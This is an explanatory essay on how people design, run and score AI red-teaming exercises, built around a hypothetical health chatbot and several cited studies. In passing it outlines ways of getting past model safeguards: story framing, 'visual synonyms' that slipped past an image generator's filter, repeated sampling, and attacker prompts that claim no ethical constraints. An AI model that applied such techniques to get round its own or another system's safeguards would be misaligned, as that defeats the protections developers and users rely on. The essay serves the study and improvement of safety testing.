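# Human judgement in red teaming and evaluation of AI systems

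## What red teaming and evaluation ask of people

Red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. A person might spend an afternoon typing questions into a chatbot to try to make it insult someone, reveal a password or recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. Evaluation is the wider term for any structured procedure for finding out what an AI system does and how well or how safely it does it. It includes both red teaming and fixed exams of several thousand questions. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 publication from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes red teaming as a key way of evaluating generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound on request.

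Red teaming and evaluation involve two jobs. Testers (often called red teamers) interact with the system and try to make it fail. Raters judge outputs that someone else gives them, usually with the help of a rubric, a written set of criteria and a scale. Sometimes one person does both, and "evaluator" covers either role where the difference does not matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found arrangements ranging from a single prompting role to separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. Exercises often end in an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as having made the system fail. This rate depends on the system, but also on which attempts people chose and how a person, or another language model acting as an AI judge, decided which of them counted.

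The term "red teaming" has no settled definition. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined it broadly as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential for misuse. Many security professionals want a narrower definition. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, including a cybersecurity specialist who said that his community does not accept work on fairness and ethics as real red teaming. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulating attacks to find technical risks, while employees of technology companies described a more interpretive job of assessing the system's responses and the human side of its use, so a contract that specifies only "red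 teaming" could mean either.

People test generative AI this way partly because older methods fit it badly. A benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a metric that turns the answers into a score, suits a system with a narrow job. The practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues pointed out that a generative model can produce an almost unlimited number of outputs, that its developers cannot fully know what its training data contains, and that the same model has a great many uses. One of them said that no one can judge an infinite number of things, so someone has to group them into kinds of desirable or undesirable behaviour. People have to decide on those groups before the first test.

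### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, which they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government using the same two colours, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, begin their history in this period, when the US government formally established the practice. In both periods, whoever played red had much the same task, which was to think like the opponent and find weaknesses in the plan before the opponent did.

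Over time, military red teaming widened into something closer to organised dissent. Israeli intelligence created a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The US Department of Defense set up formal red team units after the attacks of September 2001, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to argue against their own side's plans. Singh and colleagues describe three families of method in this tradition. Alternative analysis gives someone the job of building the strongest case against the dominant view, and that person may never touch a machine. Simulations act out an attack or a failure. Vulnerability probes collect evidence of how a real system breaks under extreme conditions.

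Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. In the 1990s, specialists with a similar job were called tiger teams, a term used earlier in aerospace engineering. Governments and newspapers had treated hackers as criminals, but officials and companies gradually began to consult them. The US Senate heard testimony from the hacker collective L0pht in 1998, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report bugs. Security professionals still distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, which measures what an intruder could exploit. A red team also examines the organisation's staff and procedures. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his job was to tell clients they needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models.

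The second tradition behind AI red teaming comes from social media. Harassment and disinformation affect people through a platform's design and don't require a flaw in its code. Companies came to rely on users to flag bad posts and on outsourced moderators to review them. Generative AI brought the two traditions together, because a company's own model now produces the offending content. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and had it look for offensive and false outputs as well as security holes. In 2022, Google DeepMind used one language model to write test cases for another, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its models and let them judge for themselves what was harmful. In August 2023, participants in a public competition at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, looked for 21 kinds of vulnerability in models from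 eight developers.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan, and that its AI version has shrunk to finding flaws in a finished model. Singh and colleagues similarly say that prompting is now the dominant method, and that it leaves out the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it. The two groups are not independent, since the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, co-produced the second work and employs or hosts two of the three writers of the first. Still, their description fits the 2022 and 2023 exercises above, nearly all of which had people test a model that already existed.

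Neither group quite resolves the tension between working outside standard procedure and producing repeatable results. Singh and colleagues explain that a standard checklist would defeat the purpose of a military red team, which is useful to the extent that it stands outside standard procedure. But an evaluation that other people will rely on needs enough fixed procedure for a second team to repeat it and check whether they get the same answer.

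### One chatbot, five decisions

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot for everyday health questions. During a trial, an employee writes that her ankle has hurt since a run two weeks ago, and the chatbot replies that she has a mild sprain that will clear up in a few days. The reply may well be correct, but her message doesn't contain enough information to be sure, and the chatbot gave no hint of that. The company decides to find out how often its product gives advice with more confidence than the evidence supports.

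People first have to decide what will count as a failure. If the team writes down "false medical statements", the ankle answer passes whenever the ankle turns out to be sprained, but the same answer fails if the team writes "names a diagnosis without saying what else it could be". Testing can't show which wording is right, because the choice depends on what the company wants to protect its users from. Feffer and colleagues describe risk coverage as something an exercise's designers decide rather than discover through testing. They held the attacker and target models fixed, changed only the instructions, and found that some properties of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. Their attackers were AI agents, so the result bears on human testers only indirectly, though the instruction templates they varied all came from exercises with people.

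Next the company chooses its testers, which determines whose knowledge the search will draw on. A nurse knows which ankle symptoms call for an X-ray, and a patient with years of joint pain knows how people phrase the question. A security specialist knows how to get round a chatbot's safeguards, but that skill is of limited use here because the users whom overconfident advice would mislead are not trying to do that. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the stated requirements for testers ranged from none to a professional licence.

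The testers then search for failures, deciding what to type, which answers to pursue and when to stop. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this an interactional mode of testing because the tester works by conversing with the system. One tester might get the sprain answer, add that the ankle is swollen and will not bear weight, and see whether the chatbot changes its answer. Another might note the failure and move on to headaches. They will come back with different findings, though neither has made a mistake. Findings also depend on the time limit, which Feffer and colleagues found ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. If a tester finds nothing in thirty minutes, the chatbot may be suitably cautious, or the tester may have needed another hour.

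Raters read each answer and decide whether it meets the definition of a failure. They may have to decide whether "probably a sprain" hedges enough, or whether a very confident answer counts as a failure even when it is correct. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that in current practice this happens after the conversation has ended. The rater therefore typically works from a transcript and has to imagine the user.

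Finally, someone with authority decides what to do. If the raters mark 30 of 400 answers (7.5 per cent) as overconfident, the company could release the chatbot, retrain it, add a warning or stop it from naming diagnoses, and it can't choose among these from the figure alone. The figure also doesn't measure how often customers will see overconfident answers. The testers were looking for failures, so their questions are probably harder than ordinary users' questions, although ordinary users may also ask things no tester thought of. The decision-maker can't interpret the figure without knowing how the testers searched for failures.

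Singh and colleagues divide most exercises to date into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour. This is a fair description of what organisers do, but it starts after someone has chosen a target and combines judging and deciding into a single "analysis". The longer list of five separates those decisions because different people often make them and because later decisions cannot correct earlier ones. For example, a careful rater can do nothing about an answer that no tester thought to elicit.

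### Two research traditions

Two bodies of research bear on these decisions, and they start from different concerns. Human factors is the study of how people perform as parts of technical systems such as cockpits and control rooms. Its researchers measure how performance changes under workload, what kinds of error people make, and which tasks a machine should take over. For the health chatbot, they would ask how many transcripts a rater can read before she begins to skim, and whether tiredness makes her miss overconfident answers or see them where there are none. If software sorts the answers for her first, they would also ask whether she checks its suggestions enough or falls into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions.

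Safety engineers warn against looking for the cause of an error only in the person who made it. Singh and colleagues cite research on the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which examined how normal, routine practice contributed to both. So if a rater approves a bad answer, the quota, the rubric and the layout of her screen deserve as much attention as the rater.

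Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) and social computing ask who does the work, on what terms, and whether the people a system affects have any say in testing it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* urges HCI researchers to attend to the people, processes and tools involved in testing, and to ground tests in the circumstances of real users. It argues that tests will otherwise miss problems such as advice that is wrong for the user's age or culture. The health chatbot's "see a doctor if it gets worse" means something different to someone who lives three hours from a clinic than to someone who lives next to one. An HCI researcher would also want to know whether the raters could tell their manager that the rubric is bad, and what would happen to them if they did.

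Researchers in the two traditions can disagree about the same data. When two raters mark the ankle answer differently, a human factors researcher will tend to suspect fatigue or an unclear instruction, while an HCI researcher will tend to ask whether the raters have had different experiences of doctors. Either could be right, and finding out requires more evidence about the raters.

Gillespie and colleagues (2024) made the broadest case for studying red teaming in the second way. They argue that it is a sociotechnical problem, in other words that people, organisations and technology form one system whose parts shape each other, and they develop the point under the headings of values, labour and harms. On values, their claim is that deciding which outputs are bad takes deliberation by teams of people, and that each company currently does this for itself, with definitions that follow its own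 priorities and brand. They suspect that a good many teams put far-off existential dangers ahead of present and tangible ones. (Someone who takes the existential dangers seriously will reject the ranking, but can accept that somebody chose it.)

On labour, they consider who does the work and how each arrangement affects the findings. Companies may rely unfairly on employees from minorities to make up for a lack of diversity on their staff. Outsourced workers have fewer protections and less secure jobs. Volunteers depend on the company's goodwill for access to the model and for any action on what they report. Ordinary users who press the thumbs-down button also supply information, but they don't know where it goes. The third heading covers harms to the testers themselves, who may suffer psychologically from the material they have to produce and read.

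Much of the support for this argument comes from an analogy with content moderation, where researchers have documented the labour conditions and their effects at length. The analogy works well for outsourcing and secrecy but is weaker for the work itself, because a moderator reviews what strangers have posted while a tester has to produce the bad material. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge both this difference and the shortage of direct research on testers, and they mainly call for a coordinated network of scholars to do that research. Their essay is best read as a set of reasoned hypotheses.

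Gillespie and colleagues' most contestable claim is that this labour will not be automated away. Some later evidence supports them. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), a paper on image generators from Google DeepMind's site, describes a system that uses adversarial prompts written by people as seeds for further tests, on the ground that automated methods alone lack the cultural knowledge to catch subtle failures. Feffer and colleagues conclude that automation still involves people, since a human being frames the task. But these findings support a weaker claim, suggesting only that human judgement stays in the process. They do not show that many people will stay in it, and a handful of skilled prompt writers might come to do what a crowd did before.

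### From the 2024 workshop to the 2026 workshop

The network began to take shape at CSCW 2024, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work held in Costa Rica that November. Zhang and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and several universities, proposed a one-day workshop there for 20 to 30 people. They noted that few if any scholars in their field had studied red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid it. They therefore chose three basic themes: what red teaming is and how the concept has changed, who does the work and under what arrangements, and how to protect the well-being of the people who do it. They also planned for participants to try red teaming by tricking a system into revealing a secret password, then provoking harmful behaviour from a popular chatbot and writing a one-page report, as an expert tester would.

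By 2026 the emphasis had moved from what red teaming is to how to do much more of it, though evaluators' well-being remained a concern. Zhang, Suh and colleagues had meanwhile paired automation with the human workforce in the title of their paper, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. In April 2026 an overlapping group of researchers and practitioners held an afternoon workshop in Barcelona at CHI, the main HCI conference. In their call for participation, on the site of HEARTS's *Human Expertise for AI Red‑Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), the organisers wrote that it remained unclear how to scale red teaming to meet organisations' demands while protecting evaluators' expertise and well-being.

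Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) divided the programme into two threads in their abstract for the same workshop. "Vision" covered goals and principles. "Build" covered resources to help people and machines test together, namely scenario libraries, role prompts for testers, and calibration methods that bring automated efforts into line with human expertise. A workshop proposal is evidence of what its organisers think urgent, and little else. Calibrating automated tests in this way requires a sound human standard. If the company with the health chatbot wants software that rates answers as its nurses do, it first has to know whether the nurses' ratings are any good.

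That question has two parts, reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. If two nurses give the same answer the same mark, or one nurse gives it the same mark in March and in May, the ratings are reliable. Some formulas correct this agreement for chance. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure, which here is overconfidence.

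A judgement can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Suppose the rubric tells the nurses to mark an answer as overconfident unless it advises the user to see a doctor. They rate 200 answers separately and agree on every one, because the chatbot ends each reply with the same stock sentence about seeing a doctor if symptoms persist. All 200 answers pass, including the ankle answer, but the nurses have only measured whether that sentence is present. The company could rewrite the rubric to ask whether the answer claims more than a clinician could know from the user's message. That is much closer to what the company wanted to find out, but the nurses would almost certainly agree less often because the question is harder. If the company instead calibrated its software to the first set of ratings, it would get an automated judge that passes the ankle answer every time.

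## Defining harm and instructing the testers

The nurses who passed the ankle answer applied their rubric correctly. The mistake came earlier, when someone defined "overconfident advice" as "does not advise the user to see a doctor". Every attack success rate depends on how a harm is turned into a rubric criterion, and most of that work happens before testing begins.

### From a worry to a scoring rule

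The translation starts with a concept, such as overconfidence, that people use in several senses. Someone then writes a definition that picks one of them, for example "the answer claims more than a clinician could know from the user's message". The prompts that testers give the chatbot stand in for all the questions that might draw an overconfident answer. The scoring rule specifies who or what judges each answer, what threshold applies, and how the judgements are combined into a rate.

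Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take their vocabulary for these steps from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure contested concepts. They call the step from concept to definition systematisation, and the step from definition to working procedure operationalisation. In their scheme, a complete definition specifies which responses count as a success for the attacker, the range of requests the exercise concerns, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's knowledge and resources. The judge, whether a nurse or a program, stands in for the success criteria, and the prompt list stands in for the range of requests.

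Keeping the steps separate helps because each can fail while the others are sound. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and a program could apply it without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

Test prompts can also fail to match a sensible definition of harm. Chu and colleagues compared many jailbreaks, meaning techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They used 160 prompts, ten for each of sixteen kinds of use that the big providers' policies restrict. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed these prompts and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten filed under political activities. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. One of the "adult content" prompts was a question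 about how the subscription model of adult websites works.

Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of the 160 prompts succeeded at the first request, with no jailbreak at all. Perhaps the models were unsafe, or perhaps many of the questions were harmless, and the rate can't distinguish the two. (The reclassification is itself a judgement, but a reader can at least check it against the prompts.)

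### Where definitions come from

Few people define harm from scratch. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who had built or reused adversarial datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a model fail. The researchers ranked eligible practitioners by downloads, citations and similar signs of use and invited the highest-ranked first, so the sample leans towards people whose work others build on. All 22 had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three of the invited industry practitioners took part.

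Twenty of the 22 described red teaming as a search through a practically endless space of possible prompts. They judged their work by how often attacks succeeded, how much of the space they covered, and how varied they were. The other two described it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, and judged it against labels fixed in advance. This difference affects how much attention the definition of harm gets. Researchers detecting hate speech have to settle what it is before scoring anything, but those searching for failures can borrow a definition from an existing dataset and concentrate on the search, which earns the technical credit.

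Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to training. They say people from reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) see a search problem, while people from natural language processing see a classification problem. The evidence for this is thin, because only four participants named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, while fourteen named language models or language processing. Most of the twenty participants who saw a search problem must therefore have come from other fields. Two people are also too few to characterise a discipline. The interviews better support the broader claim that computer scientists as a group tend to leave certain things out, although the study interviewed nobody outside computer science for comparison.

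Ten of the participants reused existing datasets and generally adopted their categories of harm along with the prompts. The best-known datasets define harm differently. One from Anthropic relies on which outputs people preferred. AdvBench counts violations of the model's own safety constraints, BeaverTails uses jailbreak success and unsafe output, and HarmBench uses a standard list that includes violence and self-harm. AdvBench's definition is nearly circular, because it treats a response as harmful if the developer meant the model not to give it. One participant filtered real conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool and then with Llama Guard, another safety classifier, so which conversations counted as harmful depended on two sets of thresholds he had not written.

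Participants also made their own choices about what to include. One drew mostly on prompts about illegal acts, which he thought more serious than false news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Each of these choices is defensible, but anyone who downloads the resulting dataset inherits the choice, quite possibly without knowing it was made.

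Using real conversations does not remove the problem. One participant fixed 22 categories before his sessions began, which made the assessment systematic but left no obvious place for unexpected harms. Another grouped behaviour they had already observed into six types, which can catch such harms but depends heavily on one team's interpretation.

Some cases were hard to judge even with categories in place. Participants were unsure whether reproducing the lyrics of a pop song infringes copyright, and whether a question about cannabis is harmful when the law differs between countries. Sometimes the model refused at first and then complied. Other times it answered a dangerous request with instructions that would never work, and it was unclear whether to judge the model's willingness to help or the actual danger. One participant asked a model in two languages whether long phone use harms the eyes.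 The English reply mocked the user and predicted blindness, while the Chinese reply told the user not to worry and to carry on. Both replies claim far more than the evidence supports, but a team looking only for alarming advice would flag only the English one.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identify three omissions across the interviews: the context of use, the type of interaction, and the particular user. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single questions and answers, although the researchers cite work by Singhania and colleagues that found some models 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Participants often did not ask "risk for whom?" If the health chatbot diagnoses "a mild sprain", that answer is more dangerous for a 75-year-old with brittle bones than for a healthy 25-year-old runner. None of the participants had worked on red teaming with an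 expert from outside computer science, though one said that judging some kinds of dangerous chemical information takes a professional.

Besides grounding tests in real users' circumstances, the researchers recommend defining risks with domain experts and scoring whole conversations. This would probably produce better definitions, but if every team writes a definition to fit its own users, the teams' rates will be hard to compare. The researchers say little about this drawback, though one participant had reused a dataset so that he could make a fair comparison with earlier papers that used it.

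### When two attack success rates can be compared

Using the same dataset is not enough for a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from the defined range, under the stated conditions. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Their analogy is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a problem that a larger trial would not fix.

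Suppose the health company has two versions of its chatbot and tests both on the same 100 questions. Version A always gives an overconfident answer to 20 of the questions and never to the other 80. Version B gives an overconfident answer to any of the questions one time in ten. One team asks each question once, while another asks each question ten times and counts it as a failure if any of the ten answers is overconfident. Version B's chance of giving ten acceptable answers in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35, so the second team finds that it fails on about 65 of the 100 questions.

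| Scoring rule | Version A | Version B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 20% | 10% (expected) | B |
| Any failure in ten answers | 20% | 65% (expected) | A |

Neither team has made an error, and the chatbots are the same in both rows. The first rule is more relevant to patients who ask a question once and act on the answer. The second is more relevant when a determined attacker can keep asking, because that person may need only one success.

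Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in published work. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, against 31 per cent for an established rival. However, they had generated 392 responses per request with their own method and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. A request with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on one try has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. A better comparison would have given the rival 392 responses per request too.

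Sampling many responses to the same prompt can greatly raise the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison and gave them, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that had looked among the safest. Chu and colleagues had reported a 31 per cent success rate for these plain prompts with one response each. With 50 responses each, and the model set to produce highly varied output, at least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts. The best jailbreak had scored 88 per cent with about 50 attempts. The two results came from different judges, so the exact five-point gap means little, but a new jailbreak ought at least to beat asking the plain question repeatedly.

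Even with matching scoring rules, the judge can distort a comparison. The expected measured rate of attack success is the share of real successes the judge catches times the true success probability, plus the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags times the remaining probability. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge assesses about 80 per cent of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rate is 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other.

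Those figures would arise if, for instance, the judge caught 76 per cent of real failures and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of acceptable responses from the first system, but caught 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 30 per cent from the second. The difference would not show up in the judge's overall accuracy. AI judges misread some models more often than others, and nurses could too, for example by being more lenient with a chatbot that writes like a colleague. The remedy is to check the judge against the intended criteria separately for each system and each method of attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely do.

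Their argument rests on selected cases from prominent papers, so it shows that bad comparisons get published and cited, but not what share of comparisons are bad. It also doesn't apply to red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. If the chatbot tells one user with a broken ankle that she has a sprain, the company has learned that this failure can happen, whatever its rate.

### Questions to settle before the first prompt

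Many of these problems are much easier to prevent than to repair, because an organisation that logged only its final rate can't recompute it under another rule. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues offered a bank of questions for planning an exercise. They had examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers, and found little agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what to report afterwards.

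Before an exercise, they ask which version of the model is under test and what safeguards are in place. They ask whether the aim is to illustrate a few weaknesses, look broadly, or assess one specific risk. They also ask why that risk comes before others, how much of it is acceptable, and what would count as success. Organisers should be able to say who is on the team, why, and what those people are likely to miss. For the exercise itself, they ask what time, computing power, access and tools are available, whether these resemble what a real adversary would have, and what instructions the testers receive. Afterwards, they ask who sees the report, what the work cost, who is responsible for fixing the problems, and how anyone will know that the fix has worked.

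Acceptable risk is the question organisers have most reason to settle early. If the health company decides in advance not to release a chatbot that gives overconfident answers to more than 5 per cent of test questions, it has to act on a result of 7.5 per cent. If it sets the limit after seeing the result, it may talk itself into accepting 7.5 per cent. All six exercises in the 2024 review found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have been right to release the models, but without a threshold set beforehand it is hard to know what finding would have stopped them.

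Feffer and colleagues also separate dissentive risks, such as hate speech, from consentive risks, such as leaking private information. People dispute the definition or seriousness of dissentive risks, but Feffer and colleagues say they agree about consentive ones regardless of context. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. Feffer and colleagues worry that dissentive risks draw effort away from harms that are unacceptable everywhere.

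The division is not this clean, as they partly concede by calling it a spectrum. They list insecure computer code as a consentive risk, but a computer security teacher might ask for it. The distinction is more useful for judging how much work a definition needs. Nearly everyone agrees that medical advice should not be overconfident, but two doctors can still disagree about whether a particular answer is overconfident, so the health company can't rely on agreement about the word.

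After defining harm, organisers must decide how specific to make the testers' instructions. Specific instructions steer testers towards harms the organisers already suspected, while vague ones let testers find new harms but also let them fall back on whatever attacks work. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, which asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", some people working against the clock kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. STAR, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, instead gives testers specific, structured instructions.

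### What the wording of the instructions changes

Feffer and colleagues tested this trade-off experimentally in a 2026 study of instruction wording. The study is named after the framing effect, people's tendency to choose differently between the same options when the description changes, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1981. Feffer and colleagues wanted to know whether red-teaming instructions similarly influence what an exercise finds.

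They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. They identified thirteen dimensions along which the instructions or their setting varied. Four concern the text of the instructions most directly: how narrow a domain it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others are the expertise required, the system and interface under attack, the rules on permitted activity, the tester's role, the method of evaluating outputs, the required format, the limits on time and queries, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives.

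Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often list things not to do, whereas instructions for AI agents tend to open by assigning a role and frequently add that the agent has no ethical constraints. The review covers only what organisers published, and some published little or nothing of what they had told their testers.

The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST (a South Korean university), the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set nine times, once for every combination of three domains of harm (to autonomy, physical or psychological) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. The least detailed versions named only the domain, the middle ones named a subdomain, and the most detailed named one specific harm within that subdomain.

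An AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and used a published procedure to revise each prompt over several attempts. The targets were five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. That makes 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced a valid item for analysis. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

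| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | low 18.3%, middle 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues analysed the attempts with a mixed model, a type of regression. It predicted whether an attempt would succeed from the four properties in the table, and allowed the baseline success rate to differ by target, domain and template. All four properties were statistically significant. Length was by far the strongest predictor, and the definition of harm only just passed the main test (*p* = 0.042). After these adjustments, short instructions did better than long ones, whereas the raw rates showed the opposite.

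The researchers suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. This is one interpretation, and the experiment doesn't test it. They also repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, once as attacker and once as target. The overall rates rose and fell as expected, and the main patterns held.

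The evidence that low and high detail both work better than a middle level is weaker than it appears from the average. In two of the three domains, the success rate fell as the instructions became more detailed, from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. The rate fell and then recovered only for psychological harm (20.7, 16.0 and 22.7 per cent), which alone produced the rebound in the average. Each domain also had only one specific harm at the highest level of detail. If models tend to refuse requests on that topic, the rate will fall for reasons largely unrelated to the level of detail. Feffer and colleagues point to strong refusals on one of the physical harm topics.

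The researchers assigned domain and detail, but they only observed length, examples and definitions. Whether an instruction set had examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five templates it came from. The comparison between 21.7 and 14.4 per cent is therefore between a few templates that also differ in many other ways, and collecting 20,812 attempts doesn't make up for having only five templates. The templates with definitions may simply be worse at prompting attacks, as Feffer and colleagues themselves suggest.

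Length varied somewhat more, across all 45 sets, but the regression has no separate term for each set. It therefore treats the roughly 460 valid attempts that share one text as nearly independent evidence about the effect of that text's length, which probably makes the *p*-values too small.

The four properties together explain 6.2 per cent of the variance in outcomes, and the whole model, including target, domain and template, explains 10.1 per cent. Low figures are common when each attempt has a yes-or-no outcome, and a rise from 14 to 22 per cent would matter to anyone running an exercise. Even so, the shares of variance explained seem low given the paper's statement that instructions "strongly shape" outcomes.

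The researchers also claim that instruction choices account for nearly as much variation as the choice of target. They estimate that a typical change of target multiplies the odds of success by 1.31 and a typical change of domain by 1.24. Starting from a 17 per cent success rate, these changes would raise it to about 21 and 20 per cent respectively. But the five targets came from only two model families, and the frontier model was harder to attack than the differences among those five would suggest. A wider range of targets would probably have made the choice of target look more important. Domain is also part of what the instruction asks for. It is useful to know that attacks on different harms succeed at different rates, but this isn't framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, where the options stay the same.

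Relying on one AI judge brings back the problem of uneven errors. If attacks written from worked examples tend to draw long, compliant-looking responses, and the judge overrates such responses, then the examples will appear to help even if they only make the judge err more often. The study doesn't report the judge's error rates for each type of instruction. About 7.5 per cent of the attempts also dropped out because of response failures, which would bias the comparison if some instructions caused more failures than others.

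Above all, the testers were AI agents, which may react to wording very differently from people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal, a response that developers train into models. A human tester, such as a nurse, is unlikely to stop work because her instructions define overconfidence. Worked examples might well affect people too, but the research on human creativity that the paper reviews suggests that extra information can make people's ideas less varied. The success rate would not measure this loss of variety, because a tester who copied the example forty times could still score very well.

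So the health company shouldn't delete the definition from its nurses' instructions in the hope of a higher success rate. It could instead randomly assign half of its testers to receive the definition and half to receive a looser brief. Raters who don't know which brief each tester received would then score the answers against the same criteria. Comparing the groups' success rates and the number of distinct kinds of overconfident answer each finds would show whether the definition helps testers search or merely narrows what they look for.

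## Choosing testers for skill, profession or lived experience

The health company could run an experiment with two sets of instructions to learn how a definition affects the testers it recruited, but it also has to decide whom to recruit. People can be good at this work because they are skilled at making models fail, have professional knowledge of medicine, or have lived experience, meaning knowledge of a harm that comes from belonging to the group it affects.

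A tester skilled at eliciting failures knows how language models behave. She knows that a model may refuse a request outright but comply when the request is put inside a story, and she can often tell from a refusal whether rewording is worth trying. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who got round DALL·E's ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI then strengthened its defences before release. But this skill doesn't enable her to judge whether an output is dangerous, or even correct. If she gets the health chatbot to recommend a dose of a painkiller, she may have to ask someone else whether the dose is wrong.

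A professional can recognise an error that looks right to everyone else. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, where most people would not notice a missing step. But professional habits can also hide failures. A nurse who types a question about an ankle will probably mention the swelling and whether it bears weight, because she always asks about them. Her question then includes the details whose absence made the chatbot overconfident, so she doesn't see that failure.

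A patient who has spent years hearing that her joint pain is nothing serious may recognise the same dismissal in an AI system's answer that a nurse finds reassuring. She also knows what people leave out when they are embarrassed or in a hurry. But she knows only one illness and perhaps two clinics, so a false statement about another condition may look plausible to her.

Zhang and colleagues sort testers into hired specialists, contractors from outsourcing firms, crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers, based on pay, required expertise and relationship to the organiser. An organiser can't tell much about an individual's knowledge from these labels. A volunteer may be a retired surgeon, and Zhang and colleagues note that crowdworkers can learn a domain on the job, as content moderators have done with violence and terrorism.

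### Recruiting a team

OpenAI identifies the risks it wants to test before choosing testers. Its staff choose the first areas for testing because they have seen the early results and know where the new model is likely to be more capable. For each area, they ideally write down who or what poses a risk, what harm could result, and who could be harmed. Outside testers then narrow or widen the areas. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but was more concerned about misleading images and biased portrayals for DALL·E 3, so the two models needed different testers.

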